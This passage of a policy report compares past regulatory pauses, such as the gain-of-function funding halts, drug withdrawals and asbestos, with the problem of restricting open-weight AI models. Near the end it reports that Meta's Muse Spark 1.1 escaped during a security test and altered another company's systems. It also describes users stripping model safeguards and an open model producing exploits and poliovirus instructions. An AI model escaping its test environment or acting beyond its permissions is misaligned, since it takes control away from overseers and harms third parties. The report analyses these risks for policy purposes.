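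In its May 2016 recommendations, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It recommended a special review of such projects before they were funded, and urged the government to find ways to oversee them regardless of who funded them.

The White House issued guidance on 9 January 2017, days before a change of president, and the health department adopted its own version on 19 December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day.

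The pause would end when the government adopted a policy, which was simple to verify. But this depended entirely on officials finishing their own work, and nothing happened if they were late. Scientists whose projects were on hold could not end the pause sooner by improving their safety measures. An automatic end after a year would have been worse in one respect, since the experiments would have resumed before Gryphon had finished the assessment. The government could instead have required officials to renew the pause every six months and explain why, so they would at least have had to justify a delay.

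### Four reviews under P3CO

Under the new review system, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), NIH staff referred a project to a group in the health department if they thought it was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that met the board's two criteria. The group examined the risks and benefits before the project received any money.

ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, published by the department's preparedness agency, lists only four projects:

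| Referred | Result |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | Funded with changes |
| 2019 | Work on enhanced pathogens refused, the rest funded |
| 2024 | Nothing funded |

The two projects from 2018 studied how bird flu viruses spread between mammals, and one was Kawaoka's. NIH reviewers judged both scientifically sound in 2013, and the pause stopped the experiments in 2014. Funds for them became available again only in 2019, more than a year after the pause officially ended.

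The total may be low partly because few scientists propose such work. Even the pause, which applied if a virus might become more transmissible or more virulent, affected only 21 projects. P3CO was narrower, applying only to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Some researchers had probably also moved to other subjects after several years of suspended funding.

The other explanation is that too few projects reached the reviewers. The group saw only the projects that NIH staff referred, and the Government Accountability Office criticized the department in 2023 for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. NIH referred two of the 11 projects that had stayed on hold under the pause. Some of the other nine had probably ended or changed by then, so the low number of referrals is weak evidence that staff let risky work through.

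The narrower definition accounts for some of the difference. To find out whether NIH staff applied it correctly, someone would have to check the projects they considered but did not refer. The group refused the enhanced-pathogen work in half its cases, so the review was not a formality.

### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the White House announced a broader oversight system, to start a year later. It combined the review of research on potential pandemic pathogens with the review of "dual-use" research, whose results could help someone cause harm. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

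Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the new policy an A minus for its clarity, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of large new burdens on scientists and the committees that would review their work.

The universities prepared for the new rules anyway, but on 5 May 2025, the day before they took effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. He also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere at least until the new policy was ready.

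The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a policy. Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as calling this "very disappointing". The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late.

### Which projects counted in 2025

The suspensions began while the policy was still being written. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, gave grant holders 12 days to check their own work for dangerous gain-of-function research and said the agency would not accept requests for exceptions.

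The definition was much wider than in 2014. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research might have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. These included making an agent more harmful, helping it infect new hosts, and making it resistant to treatment.

Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then removed those they judged did not qualify. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that the staff had made this assessment "inappropriately" and that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to come later.

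Both sides had a case. The institute's scientists were best placed to tell whether an experiment was dangerous, and suspending harmless work holds up research. But critics had complained about the same arrangement under P3CO, where the funder's own staff decided what outsiders would see. The underlying disagreement was about what to do with a project that might meet the definition. The institute thought it could continue unless it was found to meet it, and NIH's leaders thought it had to stop.

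Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for work on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged 172 more for possible suspension. If NIH had suspended those too, the total would have exceeded 210, more than ten times the number of projects that Collins said the 2014 pause had affected.

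Tuberculosis research probably fell under the suspension because much of it concerns drug resistance, one of the seven outcomes. The disease already kills more than a million people a year, so delaying work on it does harm that delaying work on a virus that exists only in a laboratory does not. Some experiments with resistant bacteria may well deserve a review. But the suspension had no exceptions, so it applied to all of them, including any that the 2014 test of urgent need would have allowed.

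### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven outcomes with some changes and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes and could seriously harm public health, agriculture, the economy, security or the environment.

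"Potential" gain-of-function research can still receive funding, but only after a single government-wide review body concludes that the project does not fall under the ban. Research counts as "potential" if relevant experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood" and the work could do the same kinds of serious harm.

Suppose experts think an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible. That risk is not trivial, so the project needs a review. The policy gives no figure for a substantial risk, so the review body must decide whether this one qualifies. If it does, the project cannot be funded. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* calls the distinction between non-trivial and substantial risk "critical" and advises institutions to prepare procedures they can defend.

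A definition based on outcomes can cover dangers that a list misses. The 2014 pause would not have covered a newly discovered virus from another family, however dangerous. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, praises the 2026 policy for recognising that no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. He also welcomes its inclusion of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

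The ban has no exemption like the one in 2014. Agency heads can ask the review body to decide within 30 days instead of the usual 90 for a public health emergency or critical national security work. But officials are supposed to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, and the government says it is not banning the development of essential medical products. The reviewers might therefore approve useful work by deciding that it isn't "dangerous". This would have much the same effect as an exemption, but would be harder to recognise than a written finding of urgent need. The body must publish yearly reports on its recommendations, which will make such decisions easier to recognise if they include the reasons.

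Scientists must declare in writing whether their projects qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project unexpectedly starts to look like such research, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules may lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. A cautious scientist will therefore declare any doubtful project, and the review body could soon have hundreds to examine, compared with four under P3CO.

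### When the suspensions end

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps research that NIH suspended in 2025 on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The policy is dated 20 July, which made the review body due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. But another section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, or until mid-January 2027. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged projects as paused.

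| | Researchers' halt, 2012 | Funding pause, 2014 | Suspension, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Making H5N1 spread more easily in mammals | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any agent or toxin, seven outcomes |
| Exemptions | None announced | Ten, for urgent need | None accepted by NIH |
| Exit condition | Researchers' own decision | Government adopts a policy | Policy, guidance and review body in place |
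| Planned length | 60 days | Less than a year | 120 days for the new policy |
| Actual length | One year | 38 months | 17 months if guidance arrived on time |

Each halt lasted at least three times as long as planned. The 2025 suspension had the hardest exit condition to meet, because even after the policy was published, scientists had to wait until both the guidance and the review body were ready.

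### Supporters and critics of the ban

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya calls the policy the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. Senator Rand Paul welcomed the 2025 suspensions, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. He has repeatedly proposed an independent agency to review risky projects before any department funds them. A law would also be harder for the next president to replace than a White House policy.

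The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should instead pay for safer facilities and better training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would make accidents rarer but would do little to prevent the misuse of published results, which was the advisory board's concern in 2011.

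Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Lipsitch, who had liked the clarity of the 2024 policy, told Reardon that in practice the new one could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". His doubt carries more weight because he supports tighter regulation. The tuberculosis suspensions show how much research a broad definition can cover, but the review body may still clear most of those projects.

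### Private money and foreign laboratories

A company that takes no federal money can still do this research. Karmella Haynes, a member of the advisory board, said in the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) that a policy covering everyone would be ideal, but that enforcing one was beyond the board's remit.

The 2026 policy goes somewhat further than the 2014 request for a voluntary halt. Universities and companies with federal life sciences funding must look for gain-of-function work among their privately funded projects too, and report it every year. The ban still applies only to federal money. Institutions without such funding are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and may become ineligible for federal money later if they don't. A footnote in the policy says that extending the ban to everyone would take new legislation.

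Shea warned in 2014 that a pause might push the research into countries with weaker rules. This is hard to verify, because foreign laboratories with other funding do not have to report their work to American officials. The United States can at least avoid paying for such a move, and the 2026 policy bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. For other countries where oversight looks inadequate, an agency must assess the risks of a potentially threatening project before funding it. But withdrawing money also removes a reason for a foreign laboratory to accept American safety conditions. If another funder steps in, the same experiment may continue with less supervision.

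## Which triggers fired, and how long action took

The gain-of-function pause of 2014 had no numerical threshold and began after accidents in laboratories that were not doing gain-of-function research. Most of the restrictions in other fields also began without a threshold being crossed. The times below are counted up to the first restriction, even if a court or regulator later ended it.

| Case | What officials watched | Threshold set beforehand | Trigger | First warning to restriction | Who had to prove what | Did it last? |
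|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrine screening, US | Laboratory tests | No | None | No restriction in 25 years | EPA: harm | – |
| Capital buffer, Europe | Credit gap | Yes | Mostly regulators' judgement | No single warning; 12 months' notice | Regulator: excessive credit | Many released it in 2020 |
| Rofecoxib, US | Trials, case reports | No | Placebo trial | 4.5 years | FDA: harm (the maker acted first) | Yes |
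| Benfluorex, France | Case reports | No | Patient comparison, insurance records | About 10 years | Regulator: harm | Yes |
| Voxelotor, worldwide | Trials | No | Deaths in trials | Unknown; 58 days from formal review | Nobody (the maker acted first) | Yes |
| Swine flu vaccine, US | Case reports | No | Cluster of cases | About 4 weeks | Officials: a likely excess | Yes |
| RotaShield, US | Trials, case reports | No | 15 reports, early study results | Over 10 months | Officials: a likely excess | Yes |
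| J&J vaccine, US | Case reports | No | Six cases | 25 days | Officials: a likely excess | Ten days |
| Asbestos, US | Studies of workers | No | EPA's finding of risk | Over 60 years | EPA: harm, and no milder remedy | Mostly lost in 1991; narrower ban since 2024 |
| DEHP, EU | Hazard data | Criteria, but no number | Official listing | Over 6 years from listing | Authorities: hazard; companies: case for continued use | Yes, with exemptions |
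| Anthrax, CDC | Accidents | No | One accident | 3 days; 8 years from a similar mistake | Nobody (CDC owned the laboratory) | Until laboratories passed a review |
| Gain-of-function pause, US | Experiments | No | Unrelated accidents | 3 years | Scientists: urgent need, for an exemption | 38 months |

Twelve cases can't give reliable rates. Most of them are well known because a restriction followed, and a harm that nobody noticed can't appear in the table. The cases also differ in several ways at once. Vaccine officials, for example, had conspicuous illnesses, good counts of doses and a simple way to stop vaccinating, so it is hard to tell how much each helped them act quickly.

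A delay can measure several times longer or shorter depending on the starting date. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) begins the history of asbestos in 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harmful effects of the dust. The first stage of the US EPA's ban came 92 years after her report but less than 11 years after EPA's own notice in 1979.

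### Thresholds, case reports and accidents

Of the measures in the table, only the capital buffer had a published number meant to prompt a restriction, and regulators mostly did not follow it. Drug regulators also use numerical thresholds, but crossing one only leads staff to examine the case reports. The EU's 0.1 per cent limit for hazardous substances in articles applies automatically once officials have listed the substance, but it mainly requires suppliers to disclose information.

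Case reports, trials and accidents therefore triggered more of these restrictions than numerical thresholds did. This is weak evidence against using thresholds, because few regulators had set one. Most case reports and laboratory accidents led to no restriction.

### Detection, decision or legal proof

Five cases have dates good enough to divide the delay into stages:

| Case | First warning to recognised signal | Signal to decision | Decision to restriction |
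|---|---|---|---|
| J&J vaccine | 24 days | 1 day | None |
| H5N1 mix-up, CDC | 47 days | 2 days or less | None |
| Rofecoxib | 11 months | 43 months | None |
| Gain-of-function pause | 3 months | 34 months | None for new funding |
| Asbestos, US | About 50 years or more | Nearly 10 years | 13 months |

For rofecoxib and gain-of-function research, most of the delay came after officials had recognised the problem. The large studies of drug withdrawals place most of the delay before the formal review, but that period includes hesitation as well as slow detection. A regulator can know about a problem for years without opening a review, as French officials did with benfluorex.

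The European Environment Agency reached a similar conclusion from 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, radiation and ozone-destroying chemicals. In many of them, governments ignored "loud and late" warnings as well as early ones. The agency had selected hazards that governments once treated as harmless, and most of the authors had been involved in the events, so these histories can't show how often governments ignore warnings. But they suggest why governments do so: as the agency points out, the costs of prevention fall soon and on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction usually come later and are harder to attribute.

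The need for legal proof caused a long delay in only one field, chemical regulation. A court rejected most of the American asbestos ban, and more than 32 years passed before EPA issued a second ban. EPA did not try again for most of that time, so the delay came from discouragement as well as litigation.

### How many alarms were false

Fear of a false alarm is one reason regulators hesitate. While preparing its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The agency acknowledged this gap and aimed to fill it in its second volume, in 2013.

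For that volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was not real. Their list sorts the 88 as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
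| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American officials' reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin label and the delay in approving irradiated food restricted a product. The vaccination campaign was a response to a flu epidemic that never came, but the vaccine was suspended because of a real harm.

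Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their evidence supports the weaker claim that critics often call an alarm false without good grounds. The 88 cases were a collection of complaints, not a sample of restrictions, so four out of 88 doesn't measure how often restrictions prove unnecessary. Another 32 cases were undecided, and some may yet prove to be false alarms. The undecided cases included DEHP, which the EU has since restricted more widely.

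The definition also leaves out alarms that caused harm without leading to regulation. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism counts as "unregulated", although it led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the review in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled some highly uncertain risks as real by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values and disputed statistical links as proven causes. If he is right, many of the doubtful cases belong in the undecided group, since uncertainty about a harm does not prove its absence. That would weaken the claim that most alarms were justified, but it would not show that most were false.

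### How much proof to require

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that a harm is real, a regulator who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes should restrict when:

p × cost of a missed warning > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed warning would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability that the danger is real exceeds 10 per cent. According to the National Academies, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify action when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit.

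Page's approach works only if the regulator counts all the harms and expenses. The National Academies note that caution may fail to protect people if it uses up scarce resources or if removing a hazard creates new risks. EPA ran into the second problem with substitutes for asbestos brakes.

### The value of waiting

A regulator can also postpone the decision. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses an invented pollutant to show when waiting is worthwhile. Factories emit 300,000 tons of it a year, and ending the emissions would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years it will do either $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability.

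Stopping the emissions now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours acting. But a regulator who waits ten years can avoid spending the $2 billion if the damage proves to be low. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a dollar spent in ten years costs 67 cents in today's money, and there is a one-half chance of having to spend it:

saving from waiting = 2 × (1 − ½ × 0.67) = $1.33 billion

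Waiting also has a cost. The factories emit for ten more years, and they continue indefinitely if the damage turns out to be low, in which case those later emissions do $1.25 billion of damage, valued at that date:

damage from waiting = 2.5 × (1 − 0.67) + ½ × 1.25 × 0.67 = $1.24 billion

Waiting is better by about $90 million, although acting now passed the ordinary test. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

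| Assumption changed | Saving from waiting ($ billion) | Damage from waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| The pollutant breaks down half as fast | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Ending the policy recovers 90 per cent of its cost | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |

A regulator has reason to act early if the harm would be hard to reverse, but also has reason to wait if the restriction would be. The same evidence can therefore justify a temporary restriction but not a permanent one. With Pindyck's numbers, acting now is better than waiting if the regulator can recover at least about three-quarters of the cost.

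Pindyck assumes that the regulator will learn the answer after ten years, whatever it does in the meantime. EPA's endocrine programme shows how badly that assumption can fail. Waiting has this kind of value only if someone is collecting the missing evidence.

### Did reversible measures come sooner?

Some of the fastest restrictions in the table were temporary. CDC closed its anthrax laboratory in three days, and officials paused the J&J vaccine after 25 days. Rofecoxib and benfluorex, by contrast, stayed on sale for years before their permanent withdrawal.

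The pattern has exceptions. The gain-of-function pause was meant to be temporary, but it began three years after the first warning. Pfizer withdrew voxelotor permanently 58 days after European regulators opened their review. It is probably easier to decide quickly when the decision can be reversed, but the vaccine and laboratory cases were also easier to act on for other reasons.

A temporary measure can have permanent costs too. In hindsight, the J&J pause probably cost more lives than it saved by preventing clots.

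### Deadlines and planned reviews

Officials missed most of the deadlines in these cases, but even a missed deadline may speed up action. After Congress added deadlines to American chemicals law in 2016, EPA was usually late, yet it restricted existing chemicals several times as fast as before. The deadlines explain only part of this increase, because the reform also gave EPA easier access to test data and removed the "least burdensome" rule. The endocrine programme had no deadline for finishing its tests and made much less progress.

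Automatic duties, such as the EU's disclosure rule for listed substances, were more dependable because they did not require another decision. But an automatic rule can favour the company, as the old American law did when the EPA let the review period for a new chemical run out.

A law can also require regulators to revisit a rule. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that both commit to reviewing a rule and gather new evidence for the review. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered this approach for fields including driverless cars and synthetic biology.

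McCray and colleagues found 32 reported initiatives, of which five qualified. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of these promises. Other agencies studied the effects of their rules or changed the rules, but did not do both. The researchers found many of their examples by asking lawyers and officials, so five out of 32 is not a measure of American regulation as a whole.

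The five programmes cover air pollution, aviation, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. None relies on a numerical threshold to start a review. For air pollution, Congress requires EPA to review its standards every five years. EPA has often been late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. But it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. As studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, EPA replaced its limit on all airborne particles with a limit on particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added another for particles under 2.5 micrometres.

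A planned review also gives people a reason to pay for research. New evidence has little practical use if everyone regards the rule as permanent. Congress funded a ten-year research programme on airborne particles because EPA would have to reconsider the standard. But agencies rarely volunteer for such reviews. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, and frequent changes can make an agency look weak and make compliance harder to enforce.

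All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who make the rules. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration sets the safety rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after critics accused the aviation agency of resisting the board's advice about faulty cargo doors on DC-10s. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80 per cent of them.

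## What carries over to open model weights

In most of the older fields, a late restriction still did some good. Patients stopped taking rofecoxib within weeks of its withdrawal, and banks can add capital against loans they have already made. A restriction imposed after a developer has published a model's weights can do much less, so a delay that was harmful for medicines could make a restriction on AI pointless. Five properties explain most of the difference.

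| | Medicine | Bank loans | Chemical | Research grant | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator recall it? | Mostly, within weeks | No, but banks can add capital | New sales only | Unspent money, but not results | No |
| Can users copy it? | Not without a factory | No | Not without a plant | Yes, with skill and a laboratory | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does anyone know who is exposed? | Partly, from prescriptions | Yes, from banks' accounts | Poorly | Yes, for laboratory staff | Only where a host keeps records |
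| Can anyone trace the harm? | With difficulty for common illnesses | Usually, from unpaid loans | Often only decades later | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Who can stop it centrally? | The maker or the drug agency | The supervisor | Makers and importers | The funder | The developer, until publication |

Research grants are the closest match to open model weights, because research results can't be recalled either. Officials objected to the bird flu papers in 2011, after the experiments were finished. But repeating those experiments took virologists and a secure laboratory, whereas anyone who downloads a model can run an exact copy on rented computers.

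According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options.

Nobody knows how many people use a published model. CDC knew how many people had received the vaccine, so it could calculate how many blood clots to expect. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The data do not cover models that companies run on their own machines.

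Harm from a model is also harder to trace than harm from a drug. A patient usually knows which tablet she took before she fell ill, but a hospital hit by ransomware doesn't know whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one.

### What a late restriction can still reach

A government can still stop a developer from publishing the weights of its next model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Testing that version before its release would be useful whatever other developers have already published.

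Regulators can also reach hosting platforms. MacCarthy argues that people need a site such as Hugging Face to obtain the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and that American law can bind both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks that export controls can work only at the right points. Ordinary companies would probably obey a ban, and many criminals would have trouble finding enough hardware elsewhere. But the effect may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models within a year. If large open models catch up after four months, controls on hosts might gain another eight months before similar models can run at home, but they would do little about servers abroad.

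The remaining option is to limit the harm people can do with weights that are already public. Besides controls on physical materials, NTIA mentions limiting access to datasets on chemical and biological weapons and making likely targets more resilient. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Although nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, Firefox's maker can reduce the risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Limits on asbestos dust played a similar role while the asbestos ban was failing in court.

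### How long the runway is

Three organisations have estimated NTIA's "policymaking runway", the time open models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each run their own tests.

| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
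| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 |
| December 2025 | AISI | External data | 4 to 8 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Two models on cyberattack tests | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 |

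The estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

These estimates also depend heavily on the tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but on AISI's short cyber tasks it was five months behind. On a long simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyberattacks. Interconnects AI adds that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models with simple standard tools, not the more elaborate software that developers train the models to use.

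Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range is 148.4 to 159.3, and the upper end is above the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week. A government should therefore plan for a lag of four to seven or eight months, and for the short end of that range if a mistake would be serious.

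If the runway is four months, the three-year median delay for drugs launched after 1960 is nine times as long, and the 12 months' notice that banks get of a higher buffer is three times as long. If the runway is seven months, they are about five times and just under twice as long. The J&J vaccine pause came 25 days after the first report of a clot, and officials then took ten days to decide whether to resume. Both periods are shorter than either runway.

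These comparisons make the older regulators' chances look better than they would have been, because the drug delays start with a published report of harm, while the runway starts when a capability appears, possibly before anyone has misused it. A government that waited for a first injury might have no runway left. Even a prompt government that took 30 days to test the closed model, 60 to decide and 30 to bring a rule into force would use all 120 days of a four-month runway, leaving no time for a lawsuit.

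Testing closed models before release would lengthen a four-month runway to up to five months, since a June 2026 executive order asks companies for up to 30 days of early access. Open models can sometimes be tested briefly as a hosted service before their weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, which left 11 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities well below those of the newest closed models, but neither institute could have stopped the release if the result had been worse.

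### When closed models give no warning

Closed models can indicate what open models will later be able to do, because open developers tend to reach the same abilities by similar methods. Some also train their models on the output of closed ones (distillation). In April 2026 AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which gave defenders good reason to prepare for open models of that strength. But AISI warned that its estimate of the lag between closed and open models could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

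The indicator fails when no closed model comes first. NTIA mentions Evo, a specialised model that works with proteins, DNA and RNA, and notes that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A university could publish such a model even if no large company had built a closed version.

Monitoring first and restricting later also fails when a company keeps a model to itself. Suppose open developers are about four months behind the company's engineers, and the company uses a new model internally for three months before outsiders can test it. The government then has about one month to act before open developers catch up.

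Another difficulty is that people can modify a published model. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. Someone could make a published model better at cyberattacks in the same way, and the result might be more capable than anything the evaluators had tested.

### Evidence first, or testing first

NTIA wanted evidence of marginal risk before any restriction. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made a detailed case for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They set out questions to ask about each kind of misuse, including what criminals can already do, what defences exist and what an open model adds. They found that existing research was too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

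This demand is sensible when the evidence can arrive in time, but even then NTIA's definition has a weakness. It compares open models with existing technologies, including closed models, so the baseline rises as those technologies improve. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 5 per cent easier than anything before it, no single release looks important, yet together they make the attack 63 per cent easier (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Officials could show the accumulated risk by comparing every model with the technology available at a fixed date. However, restricting the tenth model would still achieve little once the ninth was public.

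MacCarthy wants compulsory testing of open and closed models before release, and a ban on those that fail. Critics say testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that users can do this to closed models too, but this is a weak answer because a closed model's developer may notice and cut those users off. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, since a criminal would use that version.

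He also cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked an open Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. This shows how little protection the safeguards gave, but not that the answer would have worked or that it went beyond what a search engine would find, which is what the marginal-risk test measures.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving companies a reason to submit to testing. American AI laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. This would produce test results without a general licensing law, but only from companies that wanted the protection.

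### What to borrow from drug regulation

Several scholars have asked whether AI needs a regulator like the FDA. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported much of the idea. It wanted developers to prove their models safe and regulators to have access to information throughout a model's life. Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful, arguing in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that AI fits approval regulation poorly because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain and may spread beyond the user, and many parties build and deploy it.

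Open weights make it even harder to define the product being regulated. The FDA approves a particular drug for particular uses, and patients don't alter the tablets. Thousands of people may alter a published model, and a regulator would have to decide which altered versions were new products.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, would instead borrow from the later stage of drug regulation. According to Farahany, another law professor, Ho argues that policymakers lack evidence for either openness or closure and should collect reports of actual harm, as the FDA does for medicines.

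Such reports would be most useful for accidents, where the company using the model has less to hide, and would work badly for deliberate misuse. Doctors leave most side effects unreported even though they usually have no reason to conceal them, and a criminal has a strong reason to conceal misuse. Nobody could turn the reports into a rate either, because there is no count of users. Two features of the drug system could still carry over. EMA gives a short list of very serious events special attention without waiting for statistics, and complete reports seem to lead to faster action than vague ones.

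Companies may not report accidents if they expect punishment. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg, officials on President Trump's AI task force urged agencies in November 2026 to encourage reporting by limiting companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. A month earlier, the same task force had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report. The two messages are compatible if companies are penalized more for concealing an incident than for having one, as Texas A&M University was.

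### Foreign developers, openness and free speech

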